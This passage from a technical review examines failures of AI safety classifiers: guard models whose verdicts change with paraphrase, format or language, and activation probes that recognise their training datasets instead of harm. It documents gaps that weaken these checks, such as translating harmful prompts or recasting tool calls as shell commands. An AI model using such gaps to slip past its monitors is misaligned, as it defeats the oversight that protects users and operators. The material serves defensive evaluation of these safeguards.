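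The strongest evidence for a real fault comes from two smaller sets of paraphrases, one of refusals and one of expressions of agreement. People wrote and checked the 15 to 18 paraphrases in each set. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average safety score of 0.981 across prompts, but for at least one prompt it scored this sentence 0.96 lower than another refusal in the set. So the score can change greatly when the meaning stays the same, though for most prompts the wording of a refusal made little difference.

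### Newer tests that measure noise

Several studies from 2026 avoid doubtful paraphrases by leaving the judged text unchanged. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added text before or after 600 answers and compared the verdicts of eight automatic judges, including two guard models. They also measured a noise floor, how often a judge changes its verdict when given the same input again. Additions that affected only the tone flipped 2.1% of correct verdicts by GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% by Llama Guard 4, about four to five times the noise floor. The other language models flipped at most 0.6%.

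Noise can be larger than that. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine frontier models on cases chosen to be uncertain. Repeating the question, adding a random string to the instructions or swapping the order of two arguments changed 2% to 9% of verdicts on average. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording the rules that a judge applies switched 2.9% to 7.4% of items between pass and fail. Pinneri and Louizos don't report a noise floor, though a guard model that computes its score directly from token probabilities should have very little noise of this kind.

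In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 models that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. They reworded only the user's request, in English, and left the agent's actions unchanged. Rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose models at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a trivial change in spacing did. For ShieldAgent, a model trained for this task, the difference was 3.5 points. Translating the request had a larger effect.

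Changing the form of the action can matter much more. *ToolRosetta* (2026) presented the same tool calls in different programming formats. Frontier models stayed stable, but four of five specialized guard models did not. One of these, TS-Guard, was trained on calls written in JSON. When the calls appeared as shell commands, the share of its verdicts that changed was 15.6 percentage points higher than after a trivial edit. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe actions, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. Sensitivity to form therefore seems to be mainly a weakness of smaller, specialized models, which are also the cheapest to run on every message.

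### Consistency and calibration

Pinneri and Louizos also report that consistency training improves calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated guard model gives 100 answers a safety score of 0.8, about 80 of them should be safe. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* predictions into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by group size:

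ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

On BeaverTails, training reduced this error by 35% for the smaller Llama Guard 3 and 28% for the larger one, with smaller reductions for ShieldGemma. The error rose for both Granite Guardian models, from 0.047 to 0.089 for the smaller one. A likely explanation is that pulling extreme scores toward a common target makes a model less confident. This would help overconfident models like Llama Guard 3 but not Granite Guardian, which was already fairly well calibrated.

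The paper also describes the reverse effect, in which better calibration reduces flips. It uses temperature scaling, a standard correction that *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) had already tried on guard models. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a constant *T*. With *T* = 5, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69, while a score of 0.5 does not change.

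Temperature scaling can't move a score across the 0.5 threshold, so it can't change any verdict. Yet the average flip rate across the six guard models fell from 36.08% to 21.11%. Pinneri and Louizos explain that scaling only moves originals between bins. Many confidently safe originals that never flip end up in the ambiguous bin and lower its rate. This part of the link therefore comes from how the flip rate is measured, and the average flip rate can fall a long way without any gain in consistency.

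Changing the threshold changes verdicts, but it can also make classifiers miss more harmful prompts. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi used paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. At their default thresholds, five classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of harmless but alarming-looking prompts. With the new thresholds, they flagged between 11% and 23%, but detection of harmful prompts fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

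### The limit of consistency

A classifier that always gives the same verdict has a label flip rate of zero, just as it has a failure rate of zero for refusal phrases. Consistency training can produce such a classifier. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. When the researchers trained it only to answer paraphrased questions consistently, it learned to answer "Yes" to all of them, and its accuracy fell to chance. They prevented this by adding a loss term that rewards correct answers.

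*reWordBench* (2025) uses a similar combination for reward models, which score the quality of an AI system's answers. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, with a paraphrase *y′* and a known correct score *s*, it minimizes

(R(x, y) − s)² + α · (R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

The first term keeps the model's score R close to the correct score, and the second keeps the scores of the two versions close to each other. Pinneri and Louizos's loss has only the second kind of term. The skew-aware target seems to prevent a complete collapse, but adding the first term would be more reliable where labels exist.

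Perfect consistency can also mean that a model ignores part of its input. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed its verdict when Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the user's request, or even when they removed the request altogether. Ignoring the request did no harm on their benchmark, where Gemini was the most accurate model, because the agent's earlier steps contained enough information. It would cause errors if the same action were safe for one request and unsafe for another.

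A less extreme version of this fault is harder to notice. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) trained networks to ignore changes to a graph that leave the answer to a problem the same. One type of network then also responded less often to changes that should alter the answer (68.9% of the time, down from 97.8%). The loss appeared only when those changes resembled the edits used in training. Testing a guard model on BeaverTails might miss a similar loss, because the BeaverTails answers are unrelated to the paraphrase sets. A closer check would be to make small edits that turn harmful ToxiGen answers harmless, or harmless ones harmful, and count how often the trained model changes its verdict to match.

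## The same request in another language

Translating a request changes all its words but normally not its purpose, so a good classifier should give the same verdict in every language. Translation is a harder test than rewording within one language, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that it affected verdicts more. But a changed verdict doesn't always mean the classifier relies on a shortcut.

### Four possible causes

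If a classifier's verdict changes when a prompt is translated, the classifier may be treating the language or script itself as a cue, for example because most of the Hindi prompts in its training data were harmful. It may also understand the language poorly. The translation may have changed whether the request is harmful, in which case the new verdict is right. Or the classifier may rank prompts well in both languages but give higher scores overall in one, so that a single threshold doesn't suit both.

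| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Language as a cue | Score plainly harmless sentences in each language | Scores depend on the language although there is no harm to detect |
| Poor understanding | Translate the prompts back into English and score them again | Wrong verdicts become right, and AUC within the language is lower than in English |
| Changed harm | Ask native speakers to label the translations without seeing the originals | Their labels differ from the original ones |
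| Unsuitable threshold | Choose a threshold for each language on separate data | Errors fall to about the English level |

The cue and threshold explanations overlap. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to the log-odds of "harmful" for anything in Hindi. A harmless prompt that scores 0.20 in English scores 0.65 in Hindi, and a harmful one rises from 0.70 to 0.95. The order of the prompts stays the same, so AUC within Hindi doesn't change, and raising the Hindi threshold from 0.5 to 0.88 would give every prompt the same classification as in English. That threshold would work whatever caused the shift. To test whether a cue caused it, developers could retrain the classifier on data in which language doesn't predict the label and see whether the shift disappears.

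A shift like this also increases one kind of error while reducing the other. If false positives and false negatives both rise, the cause is more likely to be poor understanding or bad translation.

### Caught in English, missed elsewhere

*The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) tested five classifiers on four datasets that together cover 18 languages. The classifiers were OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two sizes of Granite Guardian. MultiJail has 315 English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages, and XSafety has about 2,800 machine-translated prompts that people then checked. Aya Red-teaming has about 900 prompts in each of eight languages, none of them translated from English. RTP-LX, a collection of toxic and harmless texts, is the only dataset that tests for false positives.

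All five classifiers caught more harmful prompts in some languages than in others. Vajjala shows most results as charts without numbers, but lists seven harmful MultiJail prompts that the smaller Granite Guardian caught in English and missed in one to five other languages. It missed four of the seven in Swahili and two in Italian, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little text online. These seven prompts are selected examples, so they don't give an overall rate.

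Vajjala measured false positives only for the two Granite Guardian models. Both did worse on RTP-LX's harmless texts than on its harmful ones, with especially large gaps in Swahili, Thai and Hindi. The smaller model missed harmful prompts in Swahili and Thai on one dataset and flagged too many harmless texts in the same languages on another. That fits poor understanding of those languages better than a simple shift in scores, although the two datasets contain different kinds of text.

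Some of MultiJail's labels are doubtful. Vajjala found everyday questions with no obvious harm among its "harmful" prompts. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts (14.3%) as benign or mostly harmless. Because every prompt is labelled "harmful", flagging a harmless one counts as correct. A classifier that over-flags Thai could therefore appear to understand Thai well.

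Translation errors add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The raters judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found notable faults in another 66.

Vajjala ran every classifier except OpenAI's on a laptop, using compressed versions that store weights less precisely. Compression might do more damage in less common languages, and Vajjala didn't compare the compressed models with the full ones. But *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gaps and doesn't mention compressing any of the dedicated guard models it compares. The larger Granite Guardian caught 96.1% of MultiJail's prompts in English, 85.4% in Chinese, 73.3% in Arabic and 62.9% in Thai.

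Verdicts on AI answers show a similar pattern. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared Qwen Guard's verdicts with human labels on answers to 50 harmful prompts per language, and agreement ranged from 100% in Korean to 70% in Swahili. However, the human annotators read all the answers in Korean translation, so any translation error would have lowered agreement in every language except Korean.

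### Translating a whole dataset

The usual repair is to train on translated examples. Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA built Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3, which has 386,661 samples in nine languages, from the English Aegis 2.0 data. They did it as follows:

1. A language model picks out the samples that depend on a particular culture, such as those that mention one country's identity documents. These make up about a quarter of the data.
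2. Another model rewrites these samples, still in English, to suit each target culture. Four models then label the new version, and the pipeline keeps it only if the majority label matches the original one.
3. Google Translate turns all the samples into Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese. Unlike some language models, it doesn't refuse to translate harmful text.
4. The pipeline translates each sample back into English and has an English guard model label both English versions. It drops samples whose label changes, along with those that a language model rates as badly translated.

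They also added about 10,000 English jailbreak examples and their translations. The fourth step removes many samples whose harmfulness changed in translation. But if the English guard relies on a keyword that the round trip replaces, the step also removes a good sample that would probably have helped correct the shortcut.

Joshi and colleagues used the dataset to train a new guard model from Llama 3.1. The table compares it with Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, which has the same base model but was trained only on English data, and with the strongest model from *PolyGuard* (2025). The PolyGuard models were trained on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages. Both the PolyGuard training data and its test set, PolyGuardPrompts, combine translations of WildGuardMix with real multilingual conversations. All figures are F1 scores on prompts.

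| Language | NVIDIA's test: English-only guard | NVIDIA's test: new guard | PolyGuardPrompts: English-only guard | PolyGuardPrompts: new guard | PolyGuardPrompts: PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3% | 86.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% | 87.5% |
| Arabic | 56.5% | 84.8% | 52.2% | 77.7% | 84.4% |
| German | 65.8% | 85.3% | 56.6% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| Spanish | 69.2% | 84.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 85.4% |
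| French | 64.4% | 85.5% | 60.1% | 79.3% | 84.3% |
| Hindi | 59.0% | 84.1% | 52.6% | 77.7% | 83.0% |
| Japanese | 50.0% | 85.4% | 41.8% | 77.3% | 84.8% |
| Thai | 58.4% | 84.1% | 53.0% | 77.8% | 83.5% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 85.8% | 58.8% | 79.4% | 84.9% |

The training nearly closed the gap with English on NVIDIA's own test and greatly reduced it on PolyGuardPrompts. Most of the gain came from training on filtered translations, which raised the average F1 over eight tests from 64.2% for the English-only guard to 81.7%. Cultural adaptation raised it to 82.8%, and the jailbreak examples and full filtering raised it to 84.2%. The last two gains are small enough that chance differences between training runs could explain part of them.

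The English-only guard's training seems to have weakened an ability that its base model, Llama 3.1, already had. With no guard training, Llama 3.1 averaged 77.6% on NVIDIA's test prompts when Joshi and colleagues asked it to classify them, while the English-only guard averaged 63.9%. Poor understanding therefore probably wasn't the main reason for the guard's failures. The guard may have learned English keywords that disappear in translation. It can't have learned from that training to associate foreign languages with one label, because every example was in English. It mainly missed harm, catching 91.8% of MultiJail's prompts in English and 43.5% in Arabic, compared with 96.1% and 89.2% for the new guard. Measuring the English-only guard's AUC in each language would show whether a lower threshold could have achieved some of the same improvement.

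The new guard's recall on XSafety isn't comparable between English and other languages, so it doesn't contradict these results. The guard caught 80.7% of the harmful prompts in English but only 46.7% to 50.0% in the six other languages tested. The published F1 and recall imply a precision of about 72% in English and 100% in the others, so the English version must include some prompts labeled harmless, while every prompt in the other versions is apparently labeled harmful.

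### Languages missing from the training data

Joshi and colleagues trained guards on 2 to 12 languages and tested each one on 17 languages to see how far the training carries over. Average F1 on NVIDIA's test prompts rose from 79.1% with two training languages to 84.3% with four, but only to 85.3% with twelve. On PolyGuardPrompts, it rose from 70.7% with two to 78.6% with four and 79.0% with twelve.

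These averages mix languages the guards had trained on with ones they hadn't. If the nine-language guard in this experiment is the same as the finished one, it averaged about 84.7% on NVIDIA's test and 78.7% on PolyGuardPrompts in the eight remaining languages, very close to its results in the languages it trained on. But the new languages, such as Italian, Korean, Dutch and Czech, have plenty of text online, so the result is weak evidence for how it would do in Swahili or Bengali. *CREST* (2025) relies even more on transfer to new languages, with a classifier that trains on 13 widely used languages and is meant to cover 100.

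### PolyGuard and newer guards

PolyGuard was trained on about five times as much data as NVIDIA's new guard but has a slightly lower average F1 over the eight tests, 83.1% against 84.2%. It was 5.4 points better on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts and 5.1 points worse on the responses in NVIDIA's test. Each guard did better than the other on data from its own developers, perhaps because it has learned their labeling policy or the style of their translations. NVIDIA's guard led by 4.5 points on RTP-LX, which comes from neither group.

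An average across languages can hide serious failures in one of them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) combines 30 of the languages in RTP-LX into one figure. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. Its reported averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but an operator has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels.

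*IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 88% over 11 languages. It treats the guard's similar scores on prompts and responses as evidence against excessive flagging, but a guard could over-flag both equally. *BabelSafe* (2026), a newer benchmark, measures recall and false positive rates separately, which makes it easier to check for over-flagging.

### When script becomes the cue

Training on translations can also create a shortcut. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes an early guard whose developers had translated only the harmful examples. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It classified an ordinary Chinese remark about the weather as harmful with near certainty, which is good evidence that it relied on a language cue.

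The developers then translated each harmful prompt together with a harmless one on the same topic, using 46 languages. Keeping the labels balanced was difficult because the translation models typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language. In one case, the pipeline saved a refusal in Swahili as a harmless prompt. Automatic checks of the translations were also unreliable. In a trial with Amharic, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that manual review found accurate.

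The table gives the results for the two released models, which have 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

| Language group | False positives, 0.8B | Missed harm, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | Missed harm, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
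| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* concludes that over-flagging is still well above the English level in every group. However, it compares the smaller model's results with a false positive rate of 4.3%, which comes from a different set of English benchmarks. The rates for Chinese, Japanese and Korean and for Arabic script are less than one point above the English rate in the same table. So the repair seems to have removed most of the general reaction to non-Latin script.

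The remaining problem is probably in Hindi and Thai. The overall averages in the report match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, which include only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. Vajjala also found some of the worst over-flagging in these two languages.

The models miss more harm and over-flag more in Hindi and Thai than in English, which suggests that they understand those two languages less well. Bad test translations are a less likely explanation, since PolyGuard's F1 in both languages was within five points of its English result on PolyGuardPrompts. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples, which make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. But their figures show lower shares, between 25.4% and 27.7%, for the three other non-English groups in the table. A shortage would also be more likely to make a guard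 miss harm than over-flag.

Setting a separate threshold for each language would show how many of these errors come from a shift in scores. The developers set separate thresholds for different categories of harm, but they don't report doing so for different languages.

### How chat models refuse in other languages

Studies of chat models' refusals are a useful comparison, but they don't test separate classifiers, and a chat model can recognize a harmful request and still answer it. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million responses to MultiJail from 61 configurations of 16 models, which varied how randomly the models chose words. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, which have relatively little training text. Those 22 include all 16 Grok configurations, so the pattern is less widespread than the number suggests. Grok gave unsafe answers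 to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only about 2% of its responses showed that it had misunderstood the prompt, so misunderstanding can't explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to separate several causes:

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ · [(θⱼ + δⱼʟ) − (βᵢ + γʟ + τᵢʟ)])

Here θⱼ is the general safety of model *j*, and δⱼʟ is how much that changes in language *L*. βᵢ is the difficulty of prompt *i* in English, γʟ is the added difficulty of the language, and τᵢʟ is any further difficulty of that prompt in that language. αᵢ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. A bad translation should mainly affect τᵢʟ, because it distorts the results for one prompt across many models, while a language cue in one model should mainly affect δⱼʟ.

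Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τᵢʟ, although six severe mistranslations were among the most extreme cases. Researchers could apply the same method to guard models, but they would also need harmless prompts.

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated XSTest and several other benchmarks into 11 languages for a study of two small chat models. Llama 3.1 refused 97.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5's refusal rate for harmful prompts changed much less, but it refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts in English and 13.0% to 23.7% in other languages.

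Both models received the same translations, so translation errors alone can't explain why they failed in opposite ways. Al Sahili and colleagues also had another model label the prompts, and it labeled 6.7% of the prompts it had marked harmful in English as harmless after translation. That figure probably overestimates how often translation removed the harm, because this model's labels differed from the original ones on 11.3% of the English prompts.

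The threshold explanation has some support from chat models too. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) used a classifier to help three chat models refuse harmful prompts in many languages. Harmful prompts the models still answered tended to score closer to the classifier's threshold than the ones they newly refused. But in 67.8% of the errors by one model, Qwen, the classifier had already labeled the prompt harmful, so moving the threshold wouldn't have helped.

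### Urdu in two scripts

People write Urdu both in Nastaliq, a form of the Arabic script, and in Latin letters, known as Roman Urdu, so researchers can study script separately from language. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) asked each of five general chat models to label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, translate them into English and label the translations. The "missed" column below is the share of all posts that a model called normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English.

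| Model | Missed in Urdu | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 18.0% |

Kara-Isitt and colleagues conclude that the models understood the Urdu and reacted to its script. Their main comparison can't show this, because going from Urdu to English changes the language as well as the script.

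The choice of translator also affects how often labels change. On 125 posts, the three larger models labeled the English translation differently from the Urdu original in 9.6% to 14.4% of cases when they used their own translations, 12.0% to 15.2% with Google Translate, and 19.2% to 24.8% with NLLB, an open translation model. Their labels for the Google and NLLB translations of the same post differed in 13.6% to 23.2% of cases. That is about as often as labels differed between the Urdu original and its translation, so much of the apparent effect of Urdu may come from translation.

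Labels changed least often for Roman Urdu and for posts that mix Roman Urdu with English. This suggests that the Nastaliq script itself may cause some of the changes, but each result comes from a single dataset, and the labels in the mixed-language dataset describe emotions instead of harm. A cleaner test would be to write the same posts in both scripts and compare the verdicts, without translating anything.

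Mixed-language prompts are also a gap in guard training. Every translated example in HaloGuard's data is in a single language, and its developers say this leaves prompts mixing Hindi or Tagalog with English only partly covered. Separate thresholds for each language wouldn't solve this, because an operator would first have to decide which language a mixed prompt belongs to.

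## Probes that recognise the dataset instead of the harm

Guard models and injection detectors take text as their input, while a probe uses the internal states of a language model that is already processing the text, such as the chatbot being protected. Developers hope that these states represent what a request means, which should make a probe harder to mislead by wording. But *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) report that probes do much worse on datasets they were not trained on, apparently in part because they learn to recognize the datasets themselves.

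### How to train a probe

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Training a probe takes three steps:

1. Run labeled harmful and harmless prompts through the language model without changing its weights.
2. For each prompt, save the hidden state of one token at one layer. The usual choice is the last token at a late layer, because by then the model has combined information from the whole prompt.
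3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the saved numbers.

The small classifier is often a logistic regression, which calculates

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w contains one weight for each number in h. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The language model already computes h, so the probe adds very little computation.

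A probe can learn shortcuts despite being simple. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can almost always fit 800 prompts perfectly, even if their labels are random. Many different rules will therefore fit a small training set, and the training set can't show which would work on other data.

### Near-perfect on familiar data, near zero on new data

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy was above 98% on unseen prompts from the same two datasets.

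They then tested the probes on other datasets. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for AI systems, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test sets were Dolly for harmless prompts, and HarmBench and AdvBench for harmful ones. The table gives the accuracy for three of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful training data | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
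|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

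Every HarmBench and AdvBench prompt is harmful, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. The second Gemma probe flagged none of the HarmBench prompts but 10.2% of Dolly's harmless ones, so flagging one prompt in ten at random would have worked better. A threshold set too high for the new data could explain low recall, but not a higher flag rate on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. Across all seven models, nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench.

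Using other models or layers made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench, and results were about the same for models with and without safety training.

One possible explanation is sentence form. The two harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands. AdvBench's harmful prompts are also commands. A probe that learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do very well on the training datasets but miss nearly all of AdvBench. WildGuard's data has the opposite pattern, with question words going with the harmless label.

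But the same rule would flag most of the questions in Dolly, and Dolly contains many, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood. The probes flagged only 5% to 21% of Dolly, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a question form and a sensitive topic each raise the score, and a prompt needs both to cross the threshold. Wang and colleagues didn't test sentence form separately, but rewriting the AdvBench prompts as questions would do so. If sentence form matters, recall should rise sharply even though the prompts are no more harmful.

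The researchers compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which count how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts, then choose the label that makes a new prompt more probable. On familiar data, the naive Bayes classifiers were right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. This shows that familiar data is too easy to test whether a classifier understands harm. It is weaker evidence about what the probes learned, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

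### Bread instead of bombs

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in harmful prompts with something innocent while preserving the grammar and length, so that a request to "make a bomb" became one to "make a bread". They then gave these cleaned prompts to probes trained on the original harmful ones. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy fell from 99.0% on AdvBench to 24.4% on its cleaned version.

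That figure has two opposite readings, depending on how the cleaned prompts were labelled. If they were labelled "harmless", the probe wrongly flagged 75.6% of them. If they were still labelled "harmful", it flagged only 24.4%, which would mean it correctly treated most of them as harmless.

The paper is inconsistent about how cleaned prompts are labelled. It predicts that a probe that really understood harm would perform worse on them, which makes sense only if the label is still "harmful". But in discussing the results, it says that the probes "misinterpret benign content as malicious", which requires the label "harmless". It also says in a table caption that the probes "maintain high accuracy" on cleaned prompts, which contradicts the numbers in the table.

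A follow-up experiment supports the reading that the cleaned prompts were labelled "harmless". When GPT-4o rephrased these prompts without changing their innocent meaning, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. If the label were still "harmful", the probes would have passed most of the cleaned prompts but flagged nearly all of them after rewording, which is hard to believe. The hidden states of the cleaned prompts also lay close to those of the harmful originals. So the probes almost certainly still flagged about three quarters of the cleaned prompts. The table uses this reading to convert the published accuracies.

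| Model | Source of prompts | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and rephrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The harmless training prompts in these experiments came from Alpaca, so the harmful and harmless prompts were both mostly commands. The probes must have relied on something more specific than sentence form, perhaps the stock phrasing of each harmful dataset. They also seem to react to single words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts.

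Two details of the design probably exaggerate the effect. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that resemble the original words, such as "book" for "bomb", so a cleaned prompt is nearly a copy of the harmful one. If the probe was trained on that harmful prompt, it may have flagged the copy because of the resemblance. Cleaning only prompts that were not in the probe's training data would avoid this.

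The rephrasing experiment also needs a control. The results on new datasets show that these probes label most unfamiliar prompts "harmless". Rephrasing a cleaned prompt makes it less familiar, so the probes might label it harmless for that reason alone. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would show whether the probes can still recognise harm. If they labelled most of those harmless too, their high accuracy on rephrased harmless prompts would be very weak evidence that they can tell the two apart.

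### Holding out each dataset in turn

Fomin trained probes on a much larger and more varied collection of 18 public datasets, containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The collection includes direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and injections in emails, code and tool outputs. The harmless prompts include ordinary emails and chat requests.

The usual way to test a classifier on such a collection is cross-validation. It splits the prompts at random into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been tested on. Every test part then contains prompts from all the datasets used in training. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation instead trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. This took Fomin 17 rounds, after merging one very small dataset into a similar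 one.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores below a random harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Recall varied widely between datasets. The Llama probes caught 90.8% of AdvBench when it was held out but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both contain direct harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, recall was 98.9% with Llama and 0% with the smaller Qwen model.

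Calibration may explain part of the gap. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, and the pooled AUC compares scores across probes. If one probe generally gives lower scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even if each ranks its own prompts well. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. But calibration can't explain the whole gap, because AUC within a single held-out dataset, where all scores come from one probe, was as low as 0.655.

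### Why datasets with one label invite a shortcut

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones. In these 11 datasets, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. For example, every prompt in Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password, is harmful and comes with the same system prompt about guarding the password. The emails from the company Enron are all harmless, while the emails in LLMail all contain an attack and share one layout for subject and body. A probe can classify all of these examples correctly by recognizing the format.

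Suppose a classifier scored each prompt only by the share of harmful prompts in its source dataset. Based on the published dataset sizes and labels, it would classify about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUC of about 0.97. A cross-validated AUC of 0.996 is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

Probes could easily learn to recognise the dataset instead of the harm, since the datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier on Llama's hidden states to predict which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time.

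Single-label datasets cause only part of the gap. Five datasets contain many harmful and many harmless prompts, and accuracy on these was still 12.5 points lower on average when they were held out than in cross-validation. Some of that drop may come from attacks that are new to the probe, which would make the task harder even for a probe that used no shortcut.

### Which features depend on one dataset

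Fomin looked for possible shortcuts using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero. The Llama autoencoder has 131,072 features, with about 47 active for any token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as robot role-play or dangerous chemicals, which makes a probe trained on these features easier to interpret.

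Fomin then trained this probe on all the data and again without each dataset. For feature *j*, the retention score is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset *i* is missing. The formula takes the smallest ratio, so a single dataset can give a feature a low score. Invented weights for three datasets show how it works.

| Feature | Full weight | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
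|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 / 1.0 = −0.40, set to 0 |

Feature 1 has almost the same weight whichever dataset is left out of training. Feature 2 gets most of its weight from dataset B. Feature 3 indicates harm in the full probe but harmlessness when dataset C is left out.

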